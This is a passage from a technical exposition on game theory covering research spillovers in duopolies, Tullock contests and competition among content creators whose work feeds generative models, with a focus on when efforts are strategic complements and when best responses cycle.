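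In the example, this cycle exists only for $\gamma$ between about 0.84 and 0.906. If research is any cheaper, firm 1 keeps returning to the maximum and play settles with firm 2 doing very little research. The cycle's size depends on the limit of 1.5, because small deviations grow by only 7% a round until they reach it. One-way leakage easily produces opposite slopes, but making them steep enough to prevent convergence also requires cheap research and a particular gap in starting costs. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) also extended the model to firms of different sizes.

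### Spillovers that bend the reaction curve

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the sign is the same at every level of research. Bischi and Lamantia (2001), in *Nonlinear duopoly games with positive cost externalities due to spillover effects*, built a duopoly where it changes along the way. Their firms choose only outputs. Research stays in the background, on the assumption that a firm that produces more also does more research, some of which spills over. Firm $i$'s total cost is $c_i q_i/(1 + s_i q_j)$, where $s_i$ measures how much it learns from its rival. With a price of $a - b(q_1 + q_2)$, the cross-partial of its profit is

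$$\frac{c_i s_i}{(1 + s_i q_j)^2} - b.$$

The first term is the saving from spillovers, which is largest when the rival is small. The second is the fall in price, which does not shrink as the rival grows. If $s_i$ is greater than $b/c_i$, the cross-partial is positive when the rival is small and turns negative as it grows, so the reaction curve (the graph of the best response) rises to a peak and then falls. Without spillovers, the curve would be a straight line sloping down.

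With their values $a = 10$, $b = 0.5$ and $c_1 = c_2 = 2$, and with only firm 2 learning ($s_2 = 1$), firm 2 would produce 8 if firm 1 produced nothing. Its output would peak at 8.5 when firm 1 produced 1, then fall as firm 1 produced more. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 4.25, far beyond the peak, and firm 2 produces 7.49, so the slopes there don't show that firm 2's best response rises at first.

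Bischi and Lamantia prove that the hump-shaped reaction curves in their model cross at most once. In general, such curves can cross several times, and other authors have found multiple equilibria and complicated dynamics in duopolies with them. Spillovers make it easier for both firms to survive. If firm 2's cost were 7 instead of 2, firm 2 would produce nothing without spillovers, but any $s_2$ above about 0.021 would keep it in the market.

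Whether the firms reach the equilibrium depends on how they adjust their output. If each firm best-responds to the other's last output, the equilibrium is stable whenever both firms produce in it, and the hump introduces no cycles. The numerical experiments converged from ordinary starting points.

Bischi and Lamantia also modeled firms that know less. These firms estimate their marginal profit and change their output by a percentage proportional to it. With an adjustment speed of 0.23 and no spillovers, outputs settle at 5.33 each. With $s_2 = 1$, the same firms alternate forever between outputs of (3.81, 6.46) and (4.64, 8.27). At a speed of 0.32, outputs become chaotic, and a larger one-way spillover eliminates any correlation between them. When both firms learn by similar amounts, their outputs stay almost equal for long stretches, then suddenly diverge for a while.

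Spillovers don't explain all of this, because at a speed of 0.32 the equilibrium is already unstable without them. The cycles arise because the firms take steps that are too large and overshoot. They are not best-response cycles, since a firm that could compute its best response would not take those steps.

### Similar products and more firms

The one-half threshold assumes that both firms sell the same thing. Grebel and Nesta (2017), in *Technological Spillovers, Product Market Rivalry and R&D Investment*, replace this with a number $\sigma$ that is 1 for identical products, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for products that people use together, such as cars and tyres. The sign of the cross-partial is then the sign of $2\beta - \sigma$. The less two products compete, the smaller the leak that makes research complementary, and firms with complementary products encourage each other's research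 even if nothing leaks. (The text of the article states the inequality the wrong way round, but its predictions follow the formula.)

*Competition and private R&D investment* (Grebel and Nesta, 2020) uses a version of the model with $n$ firms and has the same threshold. With identical products, firm $i$'s output depends on $n$ times its own cost, minus the sum of the other firms' costs. A unit of research by firm $j$ helps firm $i$ by $n\beta$ through its own lower cost, hurts it by 1 through firm $j$'s lower cost, and hurts it by $\beta$ through each of the $n - 2$ other firms that also learn from firm $j$. The total is $n\beta - 1 - (n-2)\beta = 2\beta - 1$, as before.

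With three or more firms and a small spillover, reversing the order of a firm's strategies no longer turns the game into one of strategic complements. But if the spillover is the same between every pair of firms, the game still has a potential, so best responses cannot cycle when firms move one at a time.

### What firms' research budgets show

Estimating these reactions is hard because a rival's research can both help a firm through technology spillovers and hurt it by taking its business. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, used panel data on US firms to separate the two effects. They measured how close firms were to each other in technology and in product markets, then used each measure to weight the outside research each firm faced. To identify causal effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives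 for research. They found that technology spillovers outweighed the loss of business to rivals, and that the gross social return to research was at least twice the private return.

That result concerns the effect of research on other firms' performance, which can be positive while the effect on their incentives is negative. In the supplement, Bloom and colleagues leave the signs of the cross-partials open. They call a firm's research and its product-market rivals' research complements if the cross-partial with the *market* pool is positive. A particular rival usually belongs to both pools, so its full effect on the firm's incentive is

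$$U_{ij} = T_{ij}\,\pi_{12} + S_{ij}\,\pi_{13},$$

where $T_{ij}$ and $S_{ij}$ are the two measures of closeness and $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{13}$ are the cross-partials with the technology and market pools. An estimate of $\pi_{13}$ alone doesn't settle whether two firms' research efforts are complements. Grebel and Nesta describe the study's finding on this reaction as ambiguous, and took it as their starting point.

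Their 2017 paper follows 315 of the world's largest manufacturing corporations from 1979 to 2005, with 5,504 yearly observations. They use overlap in two firms' patents as a proxy for $\beta$ and overlap in the industries the firms sell in as a proxy for $\sigma$. They sort pairs of firms into four groups and estimate how a firm's research spending responds to that of its average rival in each group. Because the firms influence each other at the same time, the estimates come from system GMM, a method that uses spending from earlier years to separate the two directions of influence.

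| Patents | Markets | Response to a 1% rise in rivals' research | Long-run response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | 0.093% | 0.59% |
| Similar | Different | 0.067% | 0.37% |
| Different | Different | −0.233% | −1.51% |
| Different | Similar | −0.089% | −0.47% |

All four estimates have the predicted sign and are statistically significant at the 5% level. The long-run figures are larger because firms adjust their research budgets slowly. When Grebel and Nesta divided research by firm size, the estimate in the last row was no longer significant, but the other signs did not change. The 2020 version, which uses 308 firms and a different estimator, also supports the model.

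The third row is a reason for caution, though. Overlap measures run from 0 to 1, and Grebel and Nesta rescale them to run from −1 to 1. Two firms with no patents in common thus count as raising each other's costs, which Grebel and Nesta attribute to competition for skilled workers, and two firms with no markets in common count as selling complementary products. On the original scale, both $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are near zero for pairs in the third row, so the model predicts hardly any reaction, yet the estimated reaction is strongest for these pairs. Something other than leakage and rivalry may be driving it, such as conditions that move different industries' budgets in opposite directions. The other three rows do not depend on the rescaling in this way.

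Individual pairs of firms fit the pattern less reliably. Grebel and Nesta expect Microsoft and Apple to be complements because they have similar technology and overlapping markets, but the two firms' research budgets have a correlation of −0.43 after controls. Grebel and Nesta suspect that the firms' collaboration agreement of the late 1990s is responsible.

More recent work studies firms that are not rivals. *R&D Spillovers through Buyer-Supplier Networks* (Bajgar, Ito and Timmis, 2025) examines how research spreads along supply chains in Japan, using a 2003 reform that gave large firms a tax credit on all their research spending instead of only on increases. A reform like this can show how one firm's research affects another's without the two-way influence that complicates the estimates above. But a supplier's product and its customer's usually sell together, so $\sigma$ is negative and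 theory predicts complements even without spillovers. Testing the one-half threshold requires a similar study of competing firms.

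## Why dividing a fixed prize or audience breaks complementarity

In the research duopoly, a large enough spillover makes research a strategic complement for both firms. When two writers divide a fixed audience, effort cannot be a strategic complement for both, however much they help each other. The reward rule prevents this even under the production conditions most favourable to complementarity.

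### Two quality functions

Both of the production models that Ohayon and colleagues offer have effort complementarity. In the network version,

$$Q_i = x_i\Big(q_i + \sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}x_j\Big),$$

the cross-partial of quality is $q_{ij}$, which is never negative.

In the scaling-law version, quality depends on the stock of text that a language model can draw on, $D = d + \sum_j x_j$, where $d$ is the text that already exists:

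$$Q_i = x_i\left(a + b\left[1 - \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\right), \qquad \alpha \approx 0.095,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $D_c$ are constants. Its cross-partial is

$$\frac{\partial^2 Q_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{\alpha b}{D^2}\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}\Big(d + \sum_{k \neq i}x_k - \alpha x_i\Big).$$

The term $-\alpha x_i$ appears because creator $i$'s own effort also enlarges the stock, and additions improve the model less as the stock grows. Ohayon and colleagues assume that $d$ exceeds $\alpha$, which makes the bracket positive because $x_i$ is at most 1. The complementarity can still be weak. With $a = 0$, $b = D_c = 1$ and $d = 10$, full effort gives a creator a quality of 0.204 if her only rival is idle and 0.210 if the rival works at full effort.

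### From quality to payoffs

Suppose there are two players, and player 1's payoff is $M_1(Q_1, Q_2) - c_1(x_1)$. By the chain rule, its cross-partial is

$$\frac{\partial^2 U_1}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial M_1}{\partial Q_1}\,\frac{\partial^2 Q_1}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}}_{\text{own complementarity}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial M_1}{\partial Q_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 Q_2}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}}_{\text{rival's complementarity}} + \underbrace{K_1}_{\text{curvature}}.$$

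Player 1's own effort complementarity helps. When her rival works harder, her next hour improves her articles by more, and better articles win readers.

Complementarity between the two players' efforts in producing the rival's quality hurts player 1. The harder the rival works, the more an extra hour of player 1's work improves the rival's articles, and player 1 loses readers as a result because $\partial M_1/\partial Q_2$ is negative when the two compete for an audience.

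The curvature term is

$$K_1 = \frac{\partial^2 M_1}{\partial Q_1^2}\frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial x_1}\frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial x_2} + \frac{\partial^2 M_1}{\partial Q_1 \partial Q_2}\left(\frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial x_1}\frac{\partial Q_2}{\partial x_2} + \frac{\partial Q_1}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial Q_2}{\partial x_1}\right) + \frac{\partial^2 M_1}{\partial Q_2^2}\frac{\partial Q_2}{\partial x_1}\frac{\partial Q_2}{\partial x_2}.$$

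The value of a little more quality depends on how good both players' work already is. The rival's effort changes the quality of both, and this can raise or lower that value.

In the two-creator example, suppose the platform divides the audience in proportion to quality and neither creator is working. Both qualities are 0.4, so each creator's share rises at a rate of 0.625 in her own quality and falls at the same rate in her rival's. The cross-partial of production is 0.1 for creator 2 and zero for creator 1, and the curvature terms are zero at this point. The payoff cross-partial is therefore $-0.625 \times 0.1 = -0.0625$ for creator 1 and $+0.0625$ for creator 2.

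### Two players and a fixed total

It is no accident that these numbers are opposites. If the two shares always sum to 1 and each player pays only for her own effort, then

$$U_1 + U_2 = 1 - c_1(x_1) - c_2(x_2).$$

Differentiating the right side by $x_1$ removes $c_2$, and differentiating the result by $x_2$ removes everything else. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial^2 U_1}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} = -\frac{\partial^2 U_2}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}$$

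at every pair of efforts. The qualities have dropped out of the sum, so this holds for any spillover. If one player sees strict complements, the other sees strict substitutes. Neither cross-partial can be negative anywhere only if both are zero everywhere, and then neither player's best effort depends on what the other does.

The argument also holds for whole steps in effort, so it covers reward rules with jumps. Here is how much a creator's share changes in the two-creator example when she goes from no effort to full effort.

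| | Other creator idle | Other creator at full effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator 1 | 0.029 | −0.016 | −0.045 |
| Creator 2 | 0.056 | 0.101 | +0.045 |

When creator 2 is working, creator 1 *loses* readers by working, because her effort improves creator 2's articles by more than her own. In this example, each creator's cross-partial has the same sign at every pair of efforts, so efforts are always substitutes for creator 1 and always complements for creator 2. Reversing the order of one player's strategies cannot make these opposite signs match, as the section on reordering showed.

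If the players value the audience differently, the identity holds after dividing each payoff by that player's valuation, so the cross-partials still have opposite signs. If the players are interchangeable, the cross-partials must be equal as well as opposite wherever both choose the same effort, so both are zero there.

The identity compares the two players at the same pair of efforts. Their best-response curves usually pass through different pairs, so both can still slope up over part of their range. But the curves meet at an equilibrium, so if it is interior and payoffs are strictly concave, either one curve slopes up there and the other down, or both are flat.

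### More players, or an audience that grows

With three or more players, the payoffs still add up to 1 minus everyone's costs, but the sum now includes bystanders:

$$\frac{\partial^2 U_1}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} + \frac{\partial^2 U_2}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} = -\sum_{k \geq 3}\frac{\partial^2 M_k}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}.$$

Efforts can be complements for both player 1 and player 2 if their joint effort takes enough from the others. They can even be complements for every player. Suppose three writers each choose whether to work. If exactly two of them work, those two split the audience equally, and otherwise all three share it equally. Working adds nothing to a writer's share if both others are idle, 1/6 if one of them works, and 1/3 if both do.

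Ordinary rules do not have this property. Under the proportional rule without spillovers, where $Q_i = x_i$, the cross-partial of a player's share with respect to her own effort and any rival's is positive only if she contributes more than half of the total effort. Efforts can therefore be complements for at most one player at a time, and they are substitutes for all three players when three are equally matched.

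The identity also fails when the audience grows. If the shares add up to $T(Q_1, Q_2)$ instead of 1, the two cross-partials add up to the cross-partial of $T$ with respect to efforts. Ohayon and colleagues hold traffic fixed but suggest relaxing that assumption. *Strategic Content Creation with Age of GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) includes an extension where traffic grows as a power $\gamma$ of the total quality of human and AI-generated content.

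Letting the audience grow with total quality may not be enough to restore complementarity. Suppose two writers divide an audience of $(Q_1 + Q_2)^\gamma$ in proportion to quality. Without spillovers, the cross-partials of their audiences sum to $\gamma(\gamma - 1)(x_1 + x_2)^{\gamma - 2}$. This is negative for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so efforts are strategic substitutes for at least one writer, and for both when their efforts are equal. Growth has to be combined with effort complementarity. For example, if $Q_i = x_i(1 + x_j)/2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, efforts are complements for two writers who choose the same effort when that effort is above about 0.21, and substitutes when it is below. If $\gamma = 1$, each writer's audience equals her own quality, so the writers no longer compete.

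### The Tullock contest

Removing spillovers altogether leaves the contest that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Two players compete for a prize worth $V$, effort costs 1 per unit, and player 1 wins with probability $x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$. (It makes no difference to expected payoffs whether she gets this share of the prize or this chance of winning all of it.) Both effort complementarities are zero, so only the curvature term remains:

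$$\frac{\partial^2 U_1}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} = \frac{V(x_1 - x_2)}{(x_1 + x_2)^3}.$$

Player 1 sees complements when she is ahead and substitutes when she is behind. Setting her marginal payoff, $Vx_2/(x_1 + x_2)^2 - 1$, to zero gives her best response,

$$x_1 = \sqrt{Vx_2} - x_2,$$

as long as $x_2$ is positive and no greater than $V$. It rises until the rival's effort reaches $V/4$, then falls. With $V = 1$, she chooses 0.16 against a rival at 0.04, 0.25 against one at 0.25, and 0.16 again against one at 0.64. A weak rival is cheap to beat, and a strong one is not worth fighting hard.

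In equilibrium each player chooses $V/4$, where both best-response curves peak. Although the game is not supermodular, play settles quickly. With $V = 1$, if player 2 starts at 0.04 and the players take turns responding, the next efforts are 0.16, 0.24 and then almost exactly 0.25.

Quality spillovers alter these incentives because they change who wins, but some other spillovers leave the incentives unchanged. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically equivalent contests*, consider contests where a player also receives $\beta$ times her rival's effort, whether she wins or loses. Her best response is the same as in Tullock's contest, because she cannot affect this extra amount. Equilibrium effort stays at $V/4$, while each player's payoff changes from $V/4$ to $(1 + \beta)V/4$.

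### Favourites and underdogs

Avinash Dixit (1987) described the pattern of signs in terms of who is likely to win. Efforts are strategic complements for the favourite, who has the better chance, and strategic substitutes for the underdog. Suppose player 1 values the prize at 1 and player 2 values it at 0.5. In equilibrium their efforts are 0.222 and 0.111, so player 1 wins two times in three. The slope of player 1's best response is 0.5 and the slope of player 2's is −0.25, so player 1 responds to a small increase in player 2's effort by trying harder, while player 2 responds to an increase in player 1's effort by trying less hard.

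If the players could commit to an effort in advance, the favourite would commit to slightly more than her equilibrium effort, because this discourages the underdog. The underdog would commit to slightly less, because the favourite then reduces her own effort.

In *Log-Supermodular Contests*, Kirkegaard (2024) examines how far Dixit's result extends. In his model, effort changes the probability distribution of a player's performance, and the best performance wins. If two players have the same technology, meaning access to the same distributions, efforts are strategic complements for the favourite and strategic substitutes for the underdog. This holds for a very broad class of distributions, which includes the standard models. If the players' technologies differ, efforts may not be complements for the favourite. Kirkegaard shows that they still are in equilibrium if, roughly, one player's technology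 is both more productive and more responsive to effort than the other's.

Players in Dixit's model cannot improve each other's work. Spillovers can reverse his pattern, as the two-creator example shows. When creator 1 works and creator 2 is idle, creator 1 leads with a quality of 0.45 against 0.40. Her cross-partial is about −0.061, so the two efforts are strategic substitutes for her, while they are complements for creator 2, who trails.

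Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, built a contest that allows both patterns. Player 1 wins with probability

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + (x_1 - x_2)\big(c - b(x_1 + x_2) + a x_1 x_2\big),$$

cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. Its cross-partial is $2a(x_1 - x_2)$. If $a$ is positive, more effort by the leader makes the trailing player's effort less effective, which they call suppression. If $a$ is negative, it makes the trailing player's effort more effective, which they call empowerment. Tullock's formula always produces suppression, even if efforts are first raised to some power. Sorokin and Matros expect empowerment in research races with weak patents, where a leader's discoveries spread to the firm behind. In both cases one player sees complements and the other substitutes, as the identity requires, and $a$ determines which is which.

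### What can be recovered without complementarity

Daron Acemoglu and Martin Jensen found that contests cannot be supermodular or submodular (the opposite case, where all actions are substitutes). Gama and Rietzke (2017) reply in *Robust Comparative Statics in Contests* that a contest can still be one or the other over part of its strategy space. In their model, a player who contributes $x$ against rivals who contribute a total of $y$ wins with probability $x/(R + x + y)$, where $R$ allows for the possibility that nobody wins. Her contribution and her rivals' total are complements where $x > y + R$ and substitutes where $x < y + R$.

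With $n$ identical players and positive $R$, any symmetric equilibrium must be in the second region, because $y = (n-1)x$ is at least as large as $x$. Best responses never rise there, while the line $x = y/(n-1)$ does, so they meet at most once and there is at most one symmetric equilibrium. This argument doesn't use derivatives or assume anything about the shape of the cost function.

Adding a player makes the line flatter, so each player contributes no more than before and her rivals contribute at least as much in total. In Tullock's contest with a prize of 1, for instance, going from two players to three cuts individual effort from 0.25 to 0.22, raises the rivals' total from 0.25 to 0.44, and cuts each player's payoff from 0.25 to 0.11. A more valuable prize never reduces effort in a symmetric equilibrium, but it can leave the players worse off if the marginal cost of effort falls as effort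 rises, because their total effort costs may increase by more than the value of the prize does.

These results describe symmetric equilibria when such equilibria exist. To prove that they exist, Gama and Rietzke need further conditions, such as costs that do not flatten out too quickly.

Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, allows the players to differ and works backwards from the total, as in the earlier Cournot example. In the contest with valuations of 1 and 0.5, if total effort is $X$, player $i$ is best-responding only if her share of it is $1 - X/V_i$. The two shares add up to 1 only at $X = 1/3$, which gives the equilibrium above. Jensen proves that there is exactly one pure equilibrium whenever a curvature condition holds, which is always the case when effort has diminishing returns and its cost is linear or convex.

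He also extends Dixit's distinction to many players. An "absolute favourite" has at least a 50% chance of winning against everyone else combined. She works harder when another player enters or comes to value the prize more, while the other players who are not directly affected work less. For example, if player 2's valuation rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the effort of player 1, the favourite, rises from 0.222 to 0.234.

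The third approach concerns large changes. In a contest, a slightly larger prize encourages every player directly, but it may also discourage some of them by making their rivals work harder. Escobar (2024), in *Comparative statics in strategic form games*, gives a condition that guarantees the direct effect outweighs the indirect one. Each player's marginal reward for effort must be higher after the change than before, even if rivals now work harder. Then for every old equilibrium there is a new one in which no player exerts less effort. If two players choose efforts between 0 and 1 and win with probability $x_i/(1 + x_1 + x_2)$, the condition requires the prize to more than double. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller increases may have the same effect.

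None of these results extends easily to quality spillovers. Jensen, like Gama and Rietzke, assumes that a player's contribution depends only on her own effort. Escobar assumes that effort always raises a player's own chance of winning. In the two-creator example, creator 1's effort reduces her share when creator 2 works at full effort, so a larger audience gives her more reason to stay idle. Under the proportional rule, a unique pure equilibrium exists when each player has a convex cost of producing her own quality, but Ohayon and colleagues construct a game with spillovers that has no pure equilibrium under the same rule.

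### Winner-takes-all among content producers

Under winner-takes-all, complementarity fails more abruptly. Suppose a writer raises her quality from 0.2 to 0.5. She gains nothing against a rival at 0.1, whom she already beat, the whole audience against a rival at 0.3, and nothing against a rival at 0.6, whom she still can't beat.

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) studies this kind of competition on platforms that recommend content. Each user has a list of tastes, each producer chooses the attributes of one item, and the platform shows each user the item that best matches her tastes. A producer earns 1 for every user who sees its item and pays a cost that depends on the item's overall quality. The paper proves that no pure equilibrium exists, whatever the users' tastes.

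With two producers and one user, at least one producer always has a reason to change her quality. If they tie, either can win outright by improving slightly. Otherwise, the loser should spend nothing, and the winner can then save money by lowering her quality while staying ahead.

A mixed equilibrium does exist. Suppose quality $q$ costs $q^\beta$, with $\beta \geq 1$. Each of the two producers then picks her quality at random between 0 and 1, and it falls below $q$ with probability $q^\beta$. At any quality she picks, her chance of winning therefore equals her cost, so she makes no profit on average. Profits can be positive when users have different tastes, because producers who specialise compete less directly.

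Spreading the prize across ranks does not restore a pure equilibrium with positive effort in this setting. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, let the platform set a separate prize for each rank. They prove that a pure equilibrium exists only if all the prizes are equal, in which case nobody makes an effort. With unequal prizes, there is exactly one symmetric mixed equilibrium. When costs are strictly convex, the scheme that maximises average quality gives the same prize to every rank but the last.

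These proofs rely on producers always being able to improve slightly. In Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, quality cannot exceed 1, and a pure equilibrium exists if perfect quality costs no more than the average prize. In their example, the top two of three creators get 1/2 each. If perfect quality costs 1/4, all three produce it. They tie and earn 1/3 each on average, and anyone who produced lower quality would come last and get nothing. If perfect quality costs 2/5, each creator produces it about 77% of the time and otherwise chooses a quality between 0 and 0.5.

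Effort in the spillover model also has a maximum, so two identical writers under winner-takes-all can both work at maximum effort in equilibrium if half the audience is worth that effort to each of them. This equilibrium requires an exact tie. If one writer's best work is better than the other's, the weaker writer gains nothing by working when the stronger one is at full effort. Once the weaker writer stops, the stronger one can cut back too, which gives the weaker one a chance to win again.

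## Finding best-response cycles and telling them from missing equilibria

When two writers divide a fixed audience, effort is a strategic complement for one of them wherever it is a substitute for the other, so we cannot rely on both best responses increasing to guarantee an equilibrium. We have to check separately whether best responses can cycle and whether a pure equilibrium exists. Cycles are easier to find, but finding one does not prove that there is no pure equilibrium.

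### Composing the two best responses

Suppose each player has a single action and a continuous best-response function, $b_1$ or $b_2$. If they take turns, player 2 responds to $x_1$, and player 1 then responds to player 2. One round therefore takes $x_1$ to

$$h(x_1) = b_1(b_2(x_1)).$$

If both best responses rise, or both fall, $h$ never falls, and alternating play cannot cycle. If exactly one of them falls, $h$ falls, so a value of $x_1$ below equilibrium is followed by one above it, and vice versa.

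Applying $h$ twice gives an increasing function, so player 1's action, taken every second round, always moves in the same direction and must converge. Play approaches either the equilibrium or a cycle in which each player alternates between two actions. So when one best response rises and the other falls, every best-response cycle has exactly four moves.

The slope of $h$ at an interior equilibrium is the product of the two best-response slopes. As in the research duopoly with one-way leakage, play that starts nearby converges if this product is between −1 and 0 and moves away if it is below −1. In the second case there must also be a cycle. Applying $h$ twice gives a function with a slope above 1 at the equilibrium, so its graph lies below the diagonal just to the left of that point. At $x_1 = 0$ the graph lies on or above the diagonal, so it must meet the diagonal to the left of the equilibrium,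 at an action to which play returns after two rounds but not after one.

A slope product between −1 and 0 does not rule out a cycle further from the equilibrium. Suppose $h$ equals 0.5 near $x_1 = 0.5$ but rises to 1 near $x_1 = 0$ and falls to 0 near full effort, $x_1 = 1$. Play that starts near 0.5 settles there, but play that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

The Tullock contest without spillovers shows how the rule works. If two players value the prize at $V_1$ and $V_2$ and each unit of effort costs 1, the slope product at the equilibrium is

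$$-\frac{(V_1 - V_2)^2}{4V_1V_2}.$$

With valuations of 1 and 0.5, the product of the players' best-response slopes at equilibrium is −0.125, so play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. The product falls below −1 when one player values the prize more than about 5.83 times as much as the other. Beyond that ratio, the contest still has its equilibrium, but players who take turns best-responding move away from it.

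Earlier work had shown that full best-response moves converge when all players have the same costs but often fail to when costs differ. In *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) prove that any number of players who move continuously towards their best responses always converge to the contest's only equilibrium. They add up what each player could gain by switching to her best response and show that this total shrinks to zero. They extend the result to players who take small steps and to players who respond to the average of their rivals' past actions.

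### How a helpful effort creates a cycle

Ohayon and colleagues use one rising and one falling best response to build cycles for a whole class of reward rules. The rules are smooth, a creator's share rises with her own quality, and it never rises with a rival's. If creator 1's share falls anywhere when creator 2's quality rises, their Lemma 2 constructs a game with a best-response cycle. (The lemma is a step towards characterising the reward rules that satisfy a list of axioms.)

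The game is

$$Q_1 = q_1 + \delta_1x_1, \qquad Q_2 = q_2 + \delta_2x_2(1 + \lambda x_1),$$

with costs $\tau_1x_1$ and $\tau_2x_2$. The number $\lambda$ measures how much creator 1 helps creator 2. Creator 1's marginal payoff is

$$\frac{\partial M_1}{\partial Q_1}\delta_1 + \frac{\partial M_1}{\partial Q_2}\delta_2\lambda x_2 - \tau_1.$$

The first term is what creator 1 gains from improving her own articles. The second is what she loses by improving creator 2's articles, and it is zero when creator 2 is idle. Ohayon and colleagues make $\delta_1$ small enough that the loss outweighs the gain when creator 2 is at full effort. They then set $\tau_1$ low enough that effort is worthwhile when creator 2 is idle. Creator 1 therefore works only if creator 2 does not.

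Creator 2's marginal payoff is $\frac{\partial M_2}{\partial Q_2}\delta_2(1 + \lambda x_1) - \tau_2$. The construction keeps all qualities within a small range, so that $\partial M_2/\partial Q_2$ hardly changes and the factor $1 + \lambda x_1$ decides the matter. With $\tau_2$ between the values of effort with and without creator 1's help, creator 2 works only if creator 1 does. The best responses are then

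$$(0,0) \xrightarrow{1} (1,0) \xrightarrow{2} (1,1) \xrightarrow{1} (0,1) \xrightarrow{2} (0,0).$$

Creator 1 starts working, creator 2 follows, creator 1 withdraws because she is now helping a competitor, and creator 2 stops for lack of material.

The two-creator example has this form, with $\lambda = 1$. As the previous section showed, under the proportional rule creator 1 loses readers by working when creator 2 is at full effort. In that case, she would not work even if effort were free.

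Without the spillover, creator 1 would always work and creator 2 never would, so (1, 0) would be an equilibrium. If both creators can choose only zero or full effort, (1, 0) remains an equilibrium until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.3, and above that their best responses cycle.

### All-or-nothing effort

Here are the payoffs of creators 1 and 2, in that order, under the proportional rule.

| | Creator 2 idle | Creator 2 at full effort |
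|---|---|---|
| Creator 1 idle | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.444, 0.486 |
| Creator 1 at full effort | 0.509, 0.471 | 0.409, 0.501 |

In every cell, one creator wants to switch, so there is no pure equilibrium if these are the only choices. Here the cycle does rule out a pure equilibrium, because it passes through every profile in the game.

There is one mixed equilibrium. Creator 2 gains 0.031 by working if creator 1 works and loses 0.014 if creator 1 is idle, so creator 2 is indifferent when creator 1 works with probability 0.32. Creator 1 gains 0.009 by working if creator 2 is idle and loses 0.036 if creator 2 works, so creator 1 is indifferent when creator 2 works with probability 0.21.

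Creators can learn these probabilities by responding to long-run averages instead of the latest move, a process called fictitious play. Adding each creator's cost to the other's payoff changes nobody's best response, because neither creator controls the other's cost, but it makes the payoffs always sum to 1. The game is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game, where fictitious play is known to converge. Elkind and colleagues note that the same equivalence makes fictitious play converge in two-player Tullock contests with finitely many actions. The equivalence holds with any spillovers, as long as two players divide a fixed total and each player's cost depends only on her own effort.

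### Continuous effort

If the creators can choose any effort from 0 to 1, the cycle through the corners survives, but the game now has a pure equilibrium. Write $S = Q_1 + Q_2$ for total quality. The marginal payoffs are

$$\frac{0.02 - 0.035x_2}{S^2} - 0.02 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.1(1 + x_1)Q_1}{S^2} - 0.07.$$

Total quality rises with each creator's effort, so creator 2's marginal payoff falls as she works harder, making her payoff strictly concave. Creator 1's payoff is also strictly concave when $x_2$ is below 4/7. When $x_2$ is higher, creator 1's marginal payoff is negative at every effort level, so she does best with no effort. Each creator's payoff therefore has a single peak in her own effort and is quasi-concave. Payoffs are also continuous because no quality is below 0.4, so a pure equilibrium exists by the standard fixed-point theorem for games with continuous, quasi-concave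 payoffs.

Setting both marginal payoffs to zero gives an equilibrium at $x_1 \approx 0.179$ and $x_2 \approx 0.178$. There is no other pure equilibrium, because the best responses slope in opposite directions. There is no mixed equilibrium either, because creator 2's payoff is strictly concave, which makes some intermediate effort better than randomising, and creator 1 then has a single best response.

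The best-response slopes at the equilibrium are about −17 for creator 1 and 2.8 for creator 2. Creator 1 goes from full effort to none as creator 2's effort rises from 0.13 to 0.19. The product of the slopes is about −49, so even a tiny deviation, such as creator 1 choosing 0.18 instead of 0.179, grows quickly when the creators take turns responding.

| Who moves | Effort chosen |
|---|---|
| Creator 2 | 0.181 |
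| Creator 1 | 0.128 |
| Creator 2 | 0.025 |
| Creator 1 | 1 |
| Creator 2 | 1 |
| Creator 1 | 0 |
| Creator 2 | 0 |

After that, they repeat the last four moves forever. According to *The relationship between stability and uniqueness*, local stability under best-response play implies that a game has only one equilibrium, but a unique equilibrium need not be stable.

If the creators adjust in small enough steps instead, play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it. Suppose both creators repeatedly change their efforts by a fixed multiple of their marginal payoffs. The cross-partials at the equilibrium are about −0.056 for creator 1 and +0.056 for creator 2. Because they are equal and opposite, they move the creators around the equilibrium but not away from it, while the concavity of each payoff slowly pulls them in. With a multiple of 1, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by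 about 1% per step. Above about 7, the steps overshoot and play moves away. Play also converges if both creators move part of the way towards their best responses at the same time, but only if they cover less than 4% of the distance in each step.

Both creators would be better off at the equilibrium, where they earn 0.489 and 0.495, compared with averages of 0.466 and 0.489 over the four profiles of the cycle. Readers might prefer the cycle, because total quality averages 0.90 there and is 0.83 in equilibrium.

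A computer search could easily miss this equilibrium. If the creators choose efforts from a grid with steps of 0.1, 0.01 or even 0.001, the game has no pure equilibrium, because creator 1's best response is so steep that rounding one creator's effort moves the other's too far.

### Winner-takes-all without spillovers

Ohayon and colleagues also construct two games that have no pure equilibrium at all, which together make up their Proposition 1. The game for winner-takes-all is

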